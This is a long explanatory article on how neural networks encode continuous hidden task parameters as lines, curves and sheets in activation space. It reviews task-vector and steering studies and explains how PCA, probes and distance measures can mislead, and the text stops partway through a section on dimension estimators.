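# How neural networks represent continuous task parameters: lines, curves, circles and sheets in sequence prediction

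## Hidden task parameters and the shapes that can encode them

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a series of items, such as words, numbers or points in the plane, and predicts the next one. Large language models are sequence models, as are the much smaller networks that researchers train on artificial sequences so they can control exactly what the sequences contain. Most sequence models today are transformers, which consist of stacked layers where the computation at each position can use information from earlier positions.

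The next item in a sequence often depends on a quantity that does not appear in it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives the example "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", in which the second number of each pair exceeds the first by four. The next number should therefore be 6, although the digit 4 never occurs. The offset of 4 is the sequence's latent task parameter, a hidden quantity that stays fixed within the sequence and determines how it continues. Another sequence may have an offset of 7. The network processes both with the same weights, so any difference in its behaviour must come from the examples in the input. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning.

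Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, adopt a Bayesian description of the process. Write D for the example pairs, x for the new input, y for the answer and z for the hidden task. Then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz.

The factor p(z | D) is the posterior, the probability distribution over tasks given the examples so far, and the other factor applies a given task to the new input. For "add k", a single noiseless pair determines k, so the posterior concentrates on one value after the first example. If the examples are noisy draws around a hidden mean, the posterior narrows gradually. The formula describes what an ideal predictor computes, but it doesn't specify where or in what form a network might represent z.

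### Hidden states and task vectors

At each layer and position, a transformer computes a list of numbers called its hidden state. The list has 128 entries in the small model of *Latent Concept Disentanglement* and several thousand in a large language model. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so every sequence gives one point per layer and position. Researchers usually look at the last position, where the network produces its answer.

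Two "add 4" sequences with different numbers produce different hidden states, because the hidden state also encodes the latest input and much else. Averaging the hidden states over many sequences with the same offset cancels most of this variation. The average is called a task vector, and the add-k experiments in *Latent Concept Disentanglement* compute each one from 200 sequences. Researchers usually also subtract the mean over all tasks, which leaves what differs between tasks.

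The term "task vector" first referred to directions in a network's weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, applied it to activations. They gave a language model demonstrations of a task followed by a dummy query, and copied the hidden state at the last position of an intermediate layer. They then inserted that state into a new run of the model, which received a new query and no demonstrations. Across 18 tasks, including translation and naming a country's capital, this kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the model without the inserted vector reached 10 to 20 per cent.

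In the same month Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported a related finding for more than 40 tasks. Their function vector is a sum of average outputs from a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Adding it to prompts without examples raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on six representative tasks. Adding the plain average of the hidden states raised it to only 9.5 per cent, but on prompts that contained examples with shuffled answers, the same average raised accuracy from 39.1 to 79.5 per cent. So an average hidden state can identify a task without being the best vector for making the model perform it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an explicit causal test, under which a task vector has formed if inserting it brings performance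 close to that of in-context learning and above that of a prompt without examples.

All of these tasks are discrete. When Hendel and colleagues plotted 50 task vectors for each task, every task formed its own cluster. Nothing in particular should lie between the clusters for antonyms and capitals, because no task is halfway between the two. A radius, however, can take any value between 2 and 3, and a network that handles 2.5 correctly must have a hidden state for it. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that existing task vectors failed on regression problems, where the hidden task is a numerical function. The work of 2023 therefore did not settle the geometry of continuous families of tasks.

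### Three shapes that are easy to confuse

A network might predict points moving along a circle centred on the origin, with a radius between 1 and 4 that stays fixed within each sequence. The data form a circle, but the hidden parameter is the radius, and its possible values form a line segment. A plot of the network's hidden states, with one point per radius, could in principle have almost any shape. It need not be a ring just because the data are, since its points correspond to different radii rather than different positions on a circle.

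| Task | What the data look like | Hidden parameter | Shape of the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add k to a number | pairs of numbers | the offset k | points along a line |
| Move along a circle | a circle | the radius, from 1 to 4 | an interval |
| Move along a rectangle | the outline of a rectangle | the two side lengths | a filled rectangle of possible values |
| Walk straight ahead in an unknown direction | a straight line | the heading, an angle | a circle |

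The last row is a made-up case that reverses the second, with straight data and a circular parameter. In the rectangle row, the word "rectangle" appears twice with different meanings. A path runs along four edges, whereas the possible pairs of side lengths fill a two-dimensional region.

We can ask whether the hidden states have the same shape as the parameter space. Modell (2026) formalizes this question in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Let Z be the space of parameter values and φ a map that sends each value to a point in activation space. If φ is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, its image is the representation manifold. This manifold is a curve if Z is an interval, a loop if Z is a circle, and a sheet if Z is a rectangle.

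*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses a standard theorem to show what such a map must preserve in a network. If Z is closed and bounded, the manifold has the same topology as Z, including the same number of pieces, holes and branching points. Hidden states for the radius therefore could not close up into a ring, and a rectangle of side lengths could not collapse onto a single curve. The map can still bend and stretch Z. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the hidden states for the years of the twentieth century, for example, lie along a curve that winds visibly through three dimensions. Modell and colleagues ordered the years by their position along this curve and found a rank correlation with the calendar of over 0.99.

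Both conditions on φ are assumptions about the network, and either can fail. For example, a network might give the same hidden state to every radius above 3.9. Continuity is even harder to check, because an experiment measures only finitely many values, and a smooth curve drawn through them may connect states that are in fact separate. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that this is the case for the days of the week.

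### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A manifold here means a continuous set of points that looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space when one zooms in far enough. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all of it, whether or not that space passes through the origin.

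In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) use a ring to illustrate intrinsic and embedding dimension. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring fits in a plane, so its embedding dimension is two, but a warped ring may need three or more. Both dimensions are one for a straight segment and two for a flat sheet. A manifold is curved whenever its embedding dimension is larger than its intrinsic dimension.

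*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a real language model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace, although the count is a single number. The figure of six depends partly on convention. Noise spreads measured points a little in every direction, so researchers count the dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the variation; Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80 per cent as a common threshold. This method can easily miss a dimension that the curve bends into only slightly.

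They also propose, primarily for brains, that intrinsic dimension reflects which information the activity carries and embedding dimension reflects how the system processes it.

### Tools, and a hypothesis with several versions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three of these directions gives the pictures of lines and curves common in this literature.

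A linear probe is a linear model that reads a quantity from hidden states. For a hidden state h, it outputs w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Researchers fit w and b so that the output matches the known value of the parameter as closely as possible.

Both tools suit the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and others with popularising the term in machine learning, in the form "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." That sentence covers several claims. It may apply to all features or only some. It may mean that a concept corresponds to a fixed displacement between hidden states, or that a linear probe can recover the concept.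 Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these two readings are separate hypotheses about separate mathematical objects. A linear feature may also occupy a plane rather than a single dimension. For a continuous parameter, whether the hypothesis holds can depend on which version is used.

### A code that is readable but not straight

Suppose a network stores the radius r, for r between 1 and 4, in two coordinates of its hidden state, as h(r) = (r, r²). A linear probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 returns every radius exactly, so the representation is fully linear by the probing standard.

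The points nevertheless lie on an arc of a parabola, with intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. The state for r = 1 is (1, 1) and the state for r = 4 is (4, 16). Halfway between them lies (2.5, 8.5), but the state for r = 2.5 is (2.5, 6.25), so the midpoint misses the curve by 2.25. In general, going a fraction β of the way in a straight line from the state for radius a to the state for radius b leads to a point that lies

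(1 − β)a² + βb² − ((1 − β)a + βb)² = β(1 − β)(b − a)²

above the curve. The error is zero only at the two ends and largest in the middle. Averaging causes a small version of the same thing. If a network's estimates for sequences of radius 2.5 scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2, their mean, the task vector, lands at (2.5, 6.29), slightly inside the bend.

The probe outputs 2.5 at both the midpoint and the true state, but the rest of the network may well respond differently to the two. The midpoint produces a circle of radius 2.5 if later layers use only the first coordinate, or about 2.92 if they take the square root of the second. Only an intervention on the hidden state, which researchers call steering, can show which of these happens.

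PCA alone does not settle whether the code is straight or curved either. For radii spread evenly between 1 and 4, the first principal component of this code accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variance, because r² has a much larger range than r and increases almost linearly with it, so the parabola would look like a line if judged only by explained variance.

Lying on a line is therefore a stronger condition than being linearly readable. If the code is straight, meaning h(r) = c + rv for some fixed vectors c and v with v nonzero, then a linear probe along v recovers r. A linear probe can also recover r from the parabola, which is not straight.

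A curved code plausibly helps a network because linear readouts can extract more functions of r from it. On a straight code, every linear readout has the form mr + n, so none can produce r². On the parabola, a linear readout can produce r² or any other quadratic function of r. This could be useful to a network that tracks a circle, since the points on it satisfy x² + y² = r². Modell and colleagues argue more generally that the curve needs another dimension for each further power of the parameter that a linear readout should be able to produce. They offer this as a working hypothesis about why representations curve, on the grounds that much of the computation between layers is linear.

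Whether the parabola counts as a linear representation also depends on which quantities are listed as features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a representation as linear if the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of one feature. The parabola meets this definition if r and r² are both features, but not if r is the only one, even though a linear probe can recover r perfectly. The distinction also matters in pretrained language models, where *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the mean of a distribution can be locally decodable while the hidden states that encode it follow a substantially curved path.

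## Small transformers trained on offsets, circles and rectangles

The parabola was an invented example, so it doesn't show what shape training produces in practice. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Guan Zhe Hong, Bhavya Vasudeva and four colleagues study this by training very small transformers from scratch on three tasks: adding an offset, moving along a circle and moving along a rectangle. The paper came out in June 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The conference abstract replaces "continuous latent concept" with "latent numerical concept", which fits better because the offsets in the experiments are whole numbers.

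The network resembles GPT-2 but has two layers, with one attention head in each and hidden states of 128 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. If the MLPs have the same proportions as in GPT-2, the two layers hold about 400,000 weights, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. The tasks require no knowledge of the world, so everything the network can do comes from the training sequences. By contrast, when a pretrained language model represents numbers in an unusual shape, the cause could be anywhere in its training text.

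### How the three tasks generate sequences

In the add-k task, a sequence consists of pairs (x, x + k) with the same k throughout. All numbers lie between 0 and 99, and each is a separate token with an arbitrary initial vector, so the network must learn their order from the pairs. The offsets k start at 1 and rise in steps of 3, so a network trained on four offsets is trained on 1, 4, 7 and 10, and one trained on sixteen is trained on values up to 46. In the tests, the network receives four complete pairs and the first number of a fifth, and must predict the second.

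The circular task uses points in the plane. Each circle has its centre at the origin, and its radius r comes from a fixed set of training radii drawn at random between 1 and 4. A path starts at a random angle θ₀ between 0 and 90 degrees. It then proceeds clockwise or counterclockwise in steps of varying size, with every step size repeated two, three or four times before a new one replaces it. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the step sizes, each between 0 and 1, and c is +1 or −1 depending on the direction, the angle after i steps is

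θᵢ = θ₀ + c (2π/n)(a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵢ),

where n is the number of steps, and the point at that angle is r(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ). With 13 steps, for example, a step size of 0.5 turns the point by about 14 degrees. The whole path covers half the circle on average and never more than one full turn. (The paper also prints a recursion that multiplies each point by r as it rotates it. Followed literally, this would move the points off the circle whenever r differs from 1, so the angles are the safer description.)

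To predict the next point, the network needs the radius, the current angle, the direction and the step size. The first three are easy to compute from the points so far. The step size is predictable only while it repeats, and when it changes, even an ideal predictor has to guess the new one. The radius can be computed from any single point as √(x² + y²), so it is much easier to recover than an offset, which can't be computed from any one number.

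Rectangular paths follow axis-aligned rectangles, also centred at the origin, with side lengths between 1 and 4. Each edge has five evenly spaced points. A path starts at one of the five points on the right-hand edge and goes round in either direction for 15 steps. If neighbouring edges share their corner points, this path visits each of the rectangle's 16 points once. The first point gives the width, which is twice its horizontal coordinate, but the network also needs the second point to determine the height.

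### Locating the offset in the network

Hong and colleagues first fitted linear probes to predict either the offset k or the answer from activations at four points: the output of the first MLP, the output of the second attention block, and the hidden and output layers of the second MLP. The offset became readable at the second attention block, and the answer only in the MLP that follows it. This order suggests that the network works out k and then adds it to the latest number.

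Few other parts of such a small network could do this, because only the two attention blocks can move information between positions. Plausibly, the first block brings each answer together with its input, and the second collects the resulting differences at the last position. The probe results are consistent with this account but do not test it, because the probes locate the offset without tracing how the first layer prepares it.

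The paper introduces the probing results as causal evidence, which overstates them. A probe shows that a quantity is available in the activations, but the network might not use it. An experiment in the other half of the paper does test use. In it, Gemma-2-27B, a pretrained language model, completes puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the answer (Ottawa) depends on a country that is not named in the prompt. Hong and colleagues ran the model on a different prompt, about universities and telephone codes, copied the output of one pair of attention heads, and pasted it into a run on a city-to-capital prompt. The model's top answer became the capital of the country from the other prompt in more than 40 per cent of cases, and that capital entered the top ten in at least 73 per cent, from a usual rank in the hundreds or thousands. Because the experimenters changed only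 the activations of those heads, that change must have caused the new answers. For the small networks, the comparable evidence comes from steering.

After locating the offset, the researchers took 200 sequences for each of two offsets and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of activation vectors at the second attention block. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors for the same offset were much more similar to each other than to vectors for the other offset. The task vectors are averages of these activations. The researchers repeated the procedure for circles and rectangles, using 100 sequences per task and activations from the middle of the sequence rather than the end.

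PCA on these averages gave the following results.

| Task | Values in training | Components | Share of variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add k | 4, 8 or 16 offsets, 3 apart | 1 | over 99.9% in each case | line |
| Add k | 32 offsets, 1 apart | 2 | 84.48% | two arcs |
| Add k | 32 offsets, 1 apart | 3 | 96.1% | small helix |
| Circle, clockwise | 16 radii | 2 | 97.05% | curve |
| Circle, clockwise | 32 radii | 2 | 96.44% | curve |
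| Circle, clockwise | 64 radii | 2 | 93.68% | curve |
| Circle, both directions | 32 radii | 2 | 89.1% | two curves |
| Rectangle, clockwise | 32 pairs of sides | 2 | 91.97% | sheet |

### Offsets on a line

With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the task vectors lie along a line in order of offset size, and the networks answer almost every test question correctly. The result for 16 offsets is the most informative because sixteen points could have spread over fifteen dimensions once their mean is removed, while four points can span at most three and so have little room to stray from a line. As the parabola shows, a share above 99.9 per cent doesn't by itself rule out a slight bend.

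Points on a straight line can still be unevenly spaced. Suppose the task vector for offset k is c + g(k)v, where c and v are fixed vectors and g is an increasing function. A plot would show the points in order along a line whether g(k) is k, k² or the logarithm of k. Equal changes in k produce equal displacements only if g is linear in k.

To test whether the code is straight and evenly spaced, Hong and colleagues steered the network with the blend (1 − β)t₁ + βt_K, where t₁ and t_K are the task vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, k₁ and k_K, and β is between 0 and 1. If it is, the network should behave as if the offset were (1 − β)k₁ + βk_K. For example, in the network with offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10, if a sequence has offset 1 and ends with the input 20, the answer without steering is 21. With β = 1/3, the blend corresponds to offset 4, so the answer should be 24. With β = 1, it should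 be 30.

They scored each output against the original offset, the opposite one and the intermediate target. They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from sequences with the largest offset. The target answer was usually the network's top prediction, and it was among the top three nearly 100 per cent of the time for every β they tried. When the top prediction was wrong, it was presumably off by a step or so. This is good evidence for an evenly spaced line, or at least one that the final MLP treats as evenly spaced. Because the answers are whole numbers, the test can't detect distortions much smaller than half an offset.

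It is also the best evidence in the paper that the network uses the line, because the vectors that PCA arranged in order also control the answer, including at points made by blending two of them. Hong and colleagues call the network "somewhat strikingly successful at capturing the latent concept", which seems fair for this task.

### Thirty-two offsets and a helix

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues report training a network on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart. It reached only about 90 per cent accuracy on both training and test sequences. The task vectors no longer fit on a line, or even in a plane, since two components capture 84.48 per cent of their variance and three capture 96.1 per cent. In three dimensions they appear to form a small helix. In two dimensions, the odd offsets lie on one arc and the even offsets on another.

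In the terms used here, this is a curve, although the paper describes it as a 3D manifold. There is still only one parameter, so the intrinsic dimension is at most one, and only the embedding dimension has risen, to about three. Even the word "curve" goes slightly beyond the data, because the network was given only whole-number offsets. Neighbouring offsets sit on different arcs, so it isn't clear that anything meaningful lies between them. "Helix" also describes only how the plot looks, since the paper doesn't fit a helix to the points.

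It is unclear why the shape changed, because the new setting differs from the earlier ones in several ways at once. It has twice as many offsets as the largest earlier setting, the offsets are closer together, and the network makes more mistakes. Keeping the old spacing would have been awkward, because the 32nd offset would have been 94, leaving only the inputs 0 to 5 if answers must stay below 100. A shortage of examples seems an unlikely explanation. All the networks trained for 1,000 steps, and the one with 32 offsets received 2,000 sequences per step instead of 500, or about twice as many per offset as the network with 16. Having both odd and even offsets cannot alone explain the split, since the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 also alternate between odd and even but formed a single line.

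The helix could be a solution that suits finely spaced offsets, or a stage that would have ended with more training. A run with sixteen offsets spaced 1 apart would help separate these explanations, as would training the larger network until it stopped making mistakes.

The rule is "add k" in every setting, yet the task vectors sometimes form a line and sometimes something close to a helix. This limits Hong and colleagues' claim that full control over training the small networks lets them attribute the geometry to the structure of the task alone. The geometry evidently also depends on which values of k the network has to distinguish, or on how well it has learned to do so. Pretrained models add further variety. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, handles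 add-k prompts through signals in a six-dimensional subspace, where four dimensions track the units digit and two track overall size.

### Radii on a curve

For the circular task, Hong and colleagues computed task vectors for 24 radii spaced evenly from 1 to 4. In a plot of the first two components, the radii appear in order along a smooth curve. The curve is one-dimensional and lies mostly in a plane. They sometimes call it a smooth 2D manifold, but as with the helix, "2D" is correct only for the embedding dimension.

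The variance captured by two components falls from 97.05 to 93.68 per cent as the number of training radii rises from 16 to 64. This drop may not mean that a network trained on more radii bends its curve into further dimensions, because two values for what should be the same measurement differ by nearly as much. For clockwise paths and 32 training radii, the main text gives 96.44 per cent and the appendix gives 93.55 per cent. The paper doesn't comment on the difference, which may come from a second training run.

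Clockwise and counterclockwise paths produce two separate curves. This agrees with the topological result of Modell and colleagues if direction counts as part of the task, because the parameter space is then two separate intervals. A task vector averaged over both directions would fall between the two curves, in a region that perhaps no actual sequence reaches, which is another reason to plot the directions separately.

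The training radii were drawn at random, so the 24 plotted radii need not match them. Sixteen random values between 1 and 4 typically leave at least one gap of around 0.6, wide enough for four or five of the plotted radii, which are 0.13 apart. The vectors for these unfamiliar radii still fall in order, so the network has not simply stored sixteen unrelated states. The smoothness of the curve is less surprising. The network computes a continuous function of the points' coordinates, so a slightly larger circle must produce only slightly different activations. The add-k task offers no such guarantee, because its inputs are separate tokens.

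### Steering the radius

Hong and colleagues steered the circular network as they had the add-k network, using blends of the task vectors for the first and last radii. They took the predicted point's distance from the origin as the network's radius and computed its mean squared error against the original radius, the opposite radius, and the intermediate target (1 − β)r₁ + βr_K. Over 200 sequences from each task, the error was smallest for the target. So the curve is involved in the network's predictions, and moving from one end towards the other changes the predicted radius in the expected direction.

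Accuracy matters more here than for the offsets, because the task vectors lie on a curve and a straight blend leaves it. The test is lenient, since the output only has to be closer to the target than to either end. If the two radii are 1 and 4, the target halfway between them is 2.5, and any output between 1.75 and 3.25 passes. In the parabola example, the midpoint gave a radius of either 2.5 or 2.92, depending on how later layers decode the radius, and both would pass. The ranking of the three errors therefore doesn't show whether the network responds to a blended state as it would to a natural one. Goodfire's *manifold steering* demonstration is based on the view that straight-line steering often fails to match a model's internal geometry.

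Scoring the distance from the origin also ignores where on the circle the predicted point lies, so a steered network could give the right radius but put the point at the wrong angle. Something similar happens in longer runs even without steering. *Physics 2*, a blog post on transformers trained on circular motion, describes models that receive ten points and then generate the next ninety. The larger models follow the correct path for a few steps, then jump around the circle while staying roughly on it. Those later points would score as nearly correct on a measure based only on the radius. Showing that steering changes the radius and leaves the rest of the computation intact would also require checking that the steered point continues at the right angle.

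### Two side lengths on a sheet

For the rectangular task, Hong and colleagues trained a network on 32 pairs of side lengths, then computed task vectors for a grid of 64 pairs, at least half of which the network had not seen. Two components account for 91.97 per cent of the variance, and when plotted, the task vectors form a surface along which each side length changes gradually.

The evidence for a two-dimensional sheet is the grid arrangement of the 64 points, since any set of points looks two-dimensional when projected onto two components. If the network had represented only the rectangle's area, a 1 by 4 rectangle would have landed on the same spot as a 2 by 2 one, and the points would have collapsed onto a curve. The sheet may also bend in a third direction, because the two components leave out 8 per cent of the variance. The 2025 version of the paper reports steering for offsets and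 radii but not for rectangles, so the sheet has no causal test comparable to the one for the line.

### How much of the geometry is already in the inputs

Part of the geometry for circles and rectangles has a simpler explanation, which the paper does not consider. Averaging over sequences removes the variation within a task only if that variation has the same mean in every task, which is not true in the circular case.

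Consider the raw input at the middle of a clockwise path, before any network has processed it. This point is r(cos θ, sin θ), and the distribution of θ across sequences does not depend on r. The average point for radius r is therefore

r (E[cos θ], E[sin θ]) = r m,

where E stands for the average over sequences and m is a vector that is the same for every radius. As r goes from 1 to 4, these averages move along a straight line, in perfect order. By the middle of a path the angle has changed by about 90 degrees on average, starting from an average of 45. The clockwise averages thus lie in the direction of roughly −45 degrees and the counterclockwise ones near 135 degrees, on opposite sides of the origin. So the raw inputs already give two separate, ordered sets of points, one for each direction. Looking at earlier positions as well doesn't change this, since any fixed weighted sum of points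 on the path also has an average of the form r times a constant vector.

The same holds for rectangles. Each point on the path has a horizontal coordinate proportional to the width and a vertical coordinate proportional to the height. After averaging over starting points, the mean input for a rectangle of width w and height h is (αw, βh), where α and β are constants that depend only on the position in the sequence and the direction of travel. Unless either constant is zero, these means form a flat sheet, a stretched copy of the parameter space, even though no inference has taken place.

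Unlike these averages, which lie on a straight line, the network's task vectors for circles lie on a curve, so the network must have transformed the points nonlinearly. One candidate is layer normalization, a step in GPT-2 that rescales each hidden state to a standard length before it enters an attention block or an MLP. If the states lie on a straight line that misses the origin, rescaling them all to the same length turns the line into an arc of a circle, a one-parameter curve in a plane. The plots of Hong and colleagues would look much like this if the network did little more than pass on the normalized coordinates, although its actual computation may well be more complex.

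This objection applies only partly to the steering result for radii. Steering shows that later computation depends on whatever varies along the curve, but that quantity could be a trace of where the recent points were rather than an inferred radius, because moving such a trace outward from the origin would probably move the prediction outward too. A simple control would be to run the same PCA on the raw inputs and on a network with random weights. If both gave ordered curves and sheets, the trained network's geometry would be weaker evidence of what it had learned.

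This problem affects the add-k results much less. A number token carries no magnitude and the latest input doesn't reveal the offset, so an ordered, evenly spaced line of offsets has to come from training. Add-k is the simplest of the three tasks, but it therefore gives the strongest evidence of a learned geometry.

### What the averages leave out

Each task vector is an average of many hidden states, and the percentages in the table describe only these averages. Suppose that, along the curve of radii, the standard deviation of individual states is three times the gap between neighbouring task vectors. Averaging over 100 sequences reduces the scatter by a factor of ten, to less than a third of a gap. The plotted averages would then be in nearly perfect order, but the state for any one sequence could easily lie near the task vector for a radius several places away. The network makes each prediction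 from a single sequence, so this spread matters when asking how it represents the parameter.

Hong and colleagues do show individual states for the add-k network with two offsets, and the two groups are clearly distinct, but two offsets are the easiest case. The same comparison for sixteen offsets, or for neighbouring radii, would show whether the states themselves lie close to a line or curve or whether only their means do. Scatter along the curve would suggest that the network is uncertain about the parameter, while scatter across it would suggest that the state also encodes other information, such as the current angle.

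## What PCA, probes and distances can show

Hong and colleagues found lines, curves and sheets mainly by plotting task vectors with PCA. PCA is an observational test, as are probes, distance measurements, estimates of dimension and searches for loops. In these tests, researchers record hidden states and analyse them afterwards, without changing the network. Each test supports a particular claim about geometry, but each can also give a clean positive result for a code that lacks that geometry.

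### PCA and the arch

If the first two principal components hold 97 per cent of the variance, the points lie close to a plane relative to their spread within it. This measure can miss small bends, which is why the parabola (r, r²) looked like a line. PCA can also mislead by producing a simple two-dimensional figure from points that need many dimensions.

Suppose a network encodes 24 ordered values in 24 units by switching on one more unit for each value. Value 1 is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), value 2 is (1, 1, 0, …, 0), and value 24 has every unit on. Moving up by one value shifts the state by a distance of 1, in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier steps. The path therefore spans 23 dimensions, the maximum for 24 points.

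PCA of these states has an exact solution. Component j gives value k a coordinate proportional to cos(πj(k − ½)/24), and its share of the variance is

3 / (1150 sin²(πj/48)).

The first component therefore holds 61.0 per cent of the variance, the second 15.3, the third 6.9 and the fourth 3.9, and the other 19 together hold the remaining 13 per cent. Because cos 2a = 2 cos²a − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and a plot of the two shows the 24 points in order along a parabola.

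The arch in that plot is weak evidence of a two-dimensional code. The path does bend, but it leaves every plane after two steps, so the network doesn't keep the value on a curve in a plane. The second component doesn't encode a separate quantity either, because there is only one to encode, and a linear probe that adds up the 24 units returns it exactly.

A path can also form an arch without such an orderly design, as long as it keeps moving into new dimensions. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studied paths that take every step at random. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the walk behaves much like the switched-on units. For long walks, the paper derives a share of the variance of 6/(π²j²) for component j, which is 60.8 per cent for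 the first component and 15.2 for the second. The paper puts their total at about 80 per cent, but its formula gives 76. A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted cosine curves.

Statisticians call this pattern a horseshoe, and knew it well before anyone looked for it in language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found two horseshoes, one for each party, in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. Their model of voting has the same form as the switched-on units. Each legislator has a position on a left–right line and each bill has a cut-point on it, with legislators on one side voting yes and those on the other voting no. As a legislator moves along the line, one more vote flips at each cut-point. Diaconis and colleagues also compressed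 large distances, because they trusted only the small ones, so the horseshoe is no longer an exact parabola. They explain that horseshoes are so common because, for distance tables of this kind, the first component rises steadily along the order and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other must give an arch.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem in recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that PCA produces from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. PCA uses only the variances and covariances of the data, so very different datasets can have identical components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a round cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same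 principal components.

An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how shifts produce an extra component. Applied to a radius r, the argument runs as follows. Suppose every unit responds along the same curve z, but unit i has its own strength aᵢ and a small displacement τᵢ. Its activation is then

aᵢ z(r + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(r) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(r),

and PCA finds a second component that follows the slope z′. In the neural data the displacements came from pooling cells recorded in different sessions, so the second component was an artefact of the recording. In an artificial network the displacements would be real, and so would the second dimension, but it would still carry no second quantity.

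The variance left over after the first two principal components helps distinguish a flat arc from a path that keeps turning into new dimensions. Points spread evenly along a flat half circle have 84 per cent of their variance in the first component and 16 per cent in the second, which leaves none. The switched-on units have almost the same share in the second component, but 24 per cent is left over. Their later components vary in smooth waves along the ordered values, whereas noise would give irregular scatter. Plotting the third and fourth components against the parameter therefore reveals more than re-examining the arch formed by the first two.

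Hong and colleagues' line of offsets passes this check, because its first component holds over 99.9 per cent of the variance, whereas switched-on units would give about 61 per cent. The first two components of their curve of radii also hold well above the 76 per cent that the artefact would give. But units that switch on gradually would turn the path more slowly and raise the artefact's figure, so a mild version of it remains possible for the radii.

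### Distances in a straight line and along the curve

Another method, classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), starts from a table of distances between states and finds points in a few dimensions that approximately reproduce them. As Diaconis and colleagues describe it, the method squares the distances, subtracts row and column means so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies by −½, and takes coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of the result. With ordinary straight-line distances, this gives the same layout of points as PCA.

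A method called isomap fills the table with distances along the curve instead. It links each state to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two states along the shortest route through the links. Dyer and Kording note that isomap would identify the outline of the dinosaur as a single line, whereas PCA finds two dimensions.

In the switched-on-units code, the straight-line distance between values i and j is √|i − j|, and the distance along the path is |i − j|. MDS on the straight-line distances produces the parabola, while MDS on the path distances produces a straight line of evenly spaced points. The line shows that the states form a one-dimensional sequence, and the parabola shows that this sequence bends through activation space.

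The length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends is a simple measure of bending. This ratio is 1 for a line, 1.57 for a half circle and 4.8 for the switched-on units, but it ignores uneven spacing. For the parabola (r, r²) with r from 1 to 4, the ratio is only 1.003, yet a network set to the state halfway between the ends might respond with a radius of 2.92 instead of 2.5. Most of that error arises because the states for large radii lie much further apart than those for small ones, which puts the midpoint close to the state for 2.92.

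Noise lengthens the path between states. If 24 states lie on a straight line, 0.1 apart, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 128 dimensions raises the typical distance between neighbours from 0.1 to about 0.19 but hardly changes the distance between the two ends. The ratio of path length to end-to-end distance is then about 1.9, so the line appears more bent than a half circle. Averaging 100 sequences for each value reduces the ratio to 1.01. The path can also come out too short when a curve passes close to itself, as a tight helix does, because links can jump from one turn to the next.

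### Counting dimensions and finding loops

Intrinsic-dimension estimators try to recover the number of parameters without any labels. Many of them use the rate at which a state gains neighbours as the search radius grows. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, and on a sheet it quadruples it. If N(R) is the number of neighbours within distance R, the estimated dimension is

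log(N(2R) / N(R)) / log 2.

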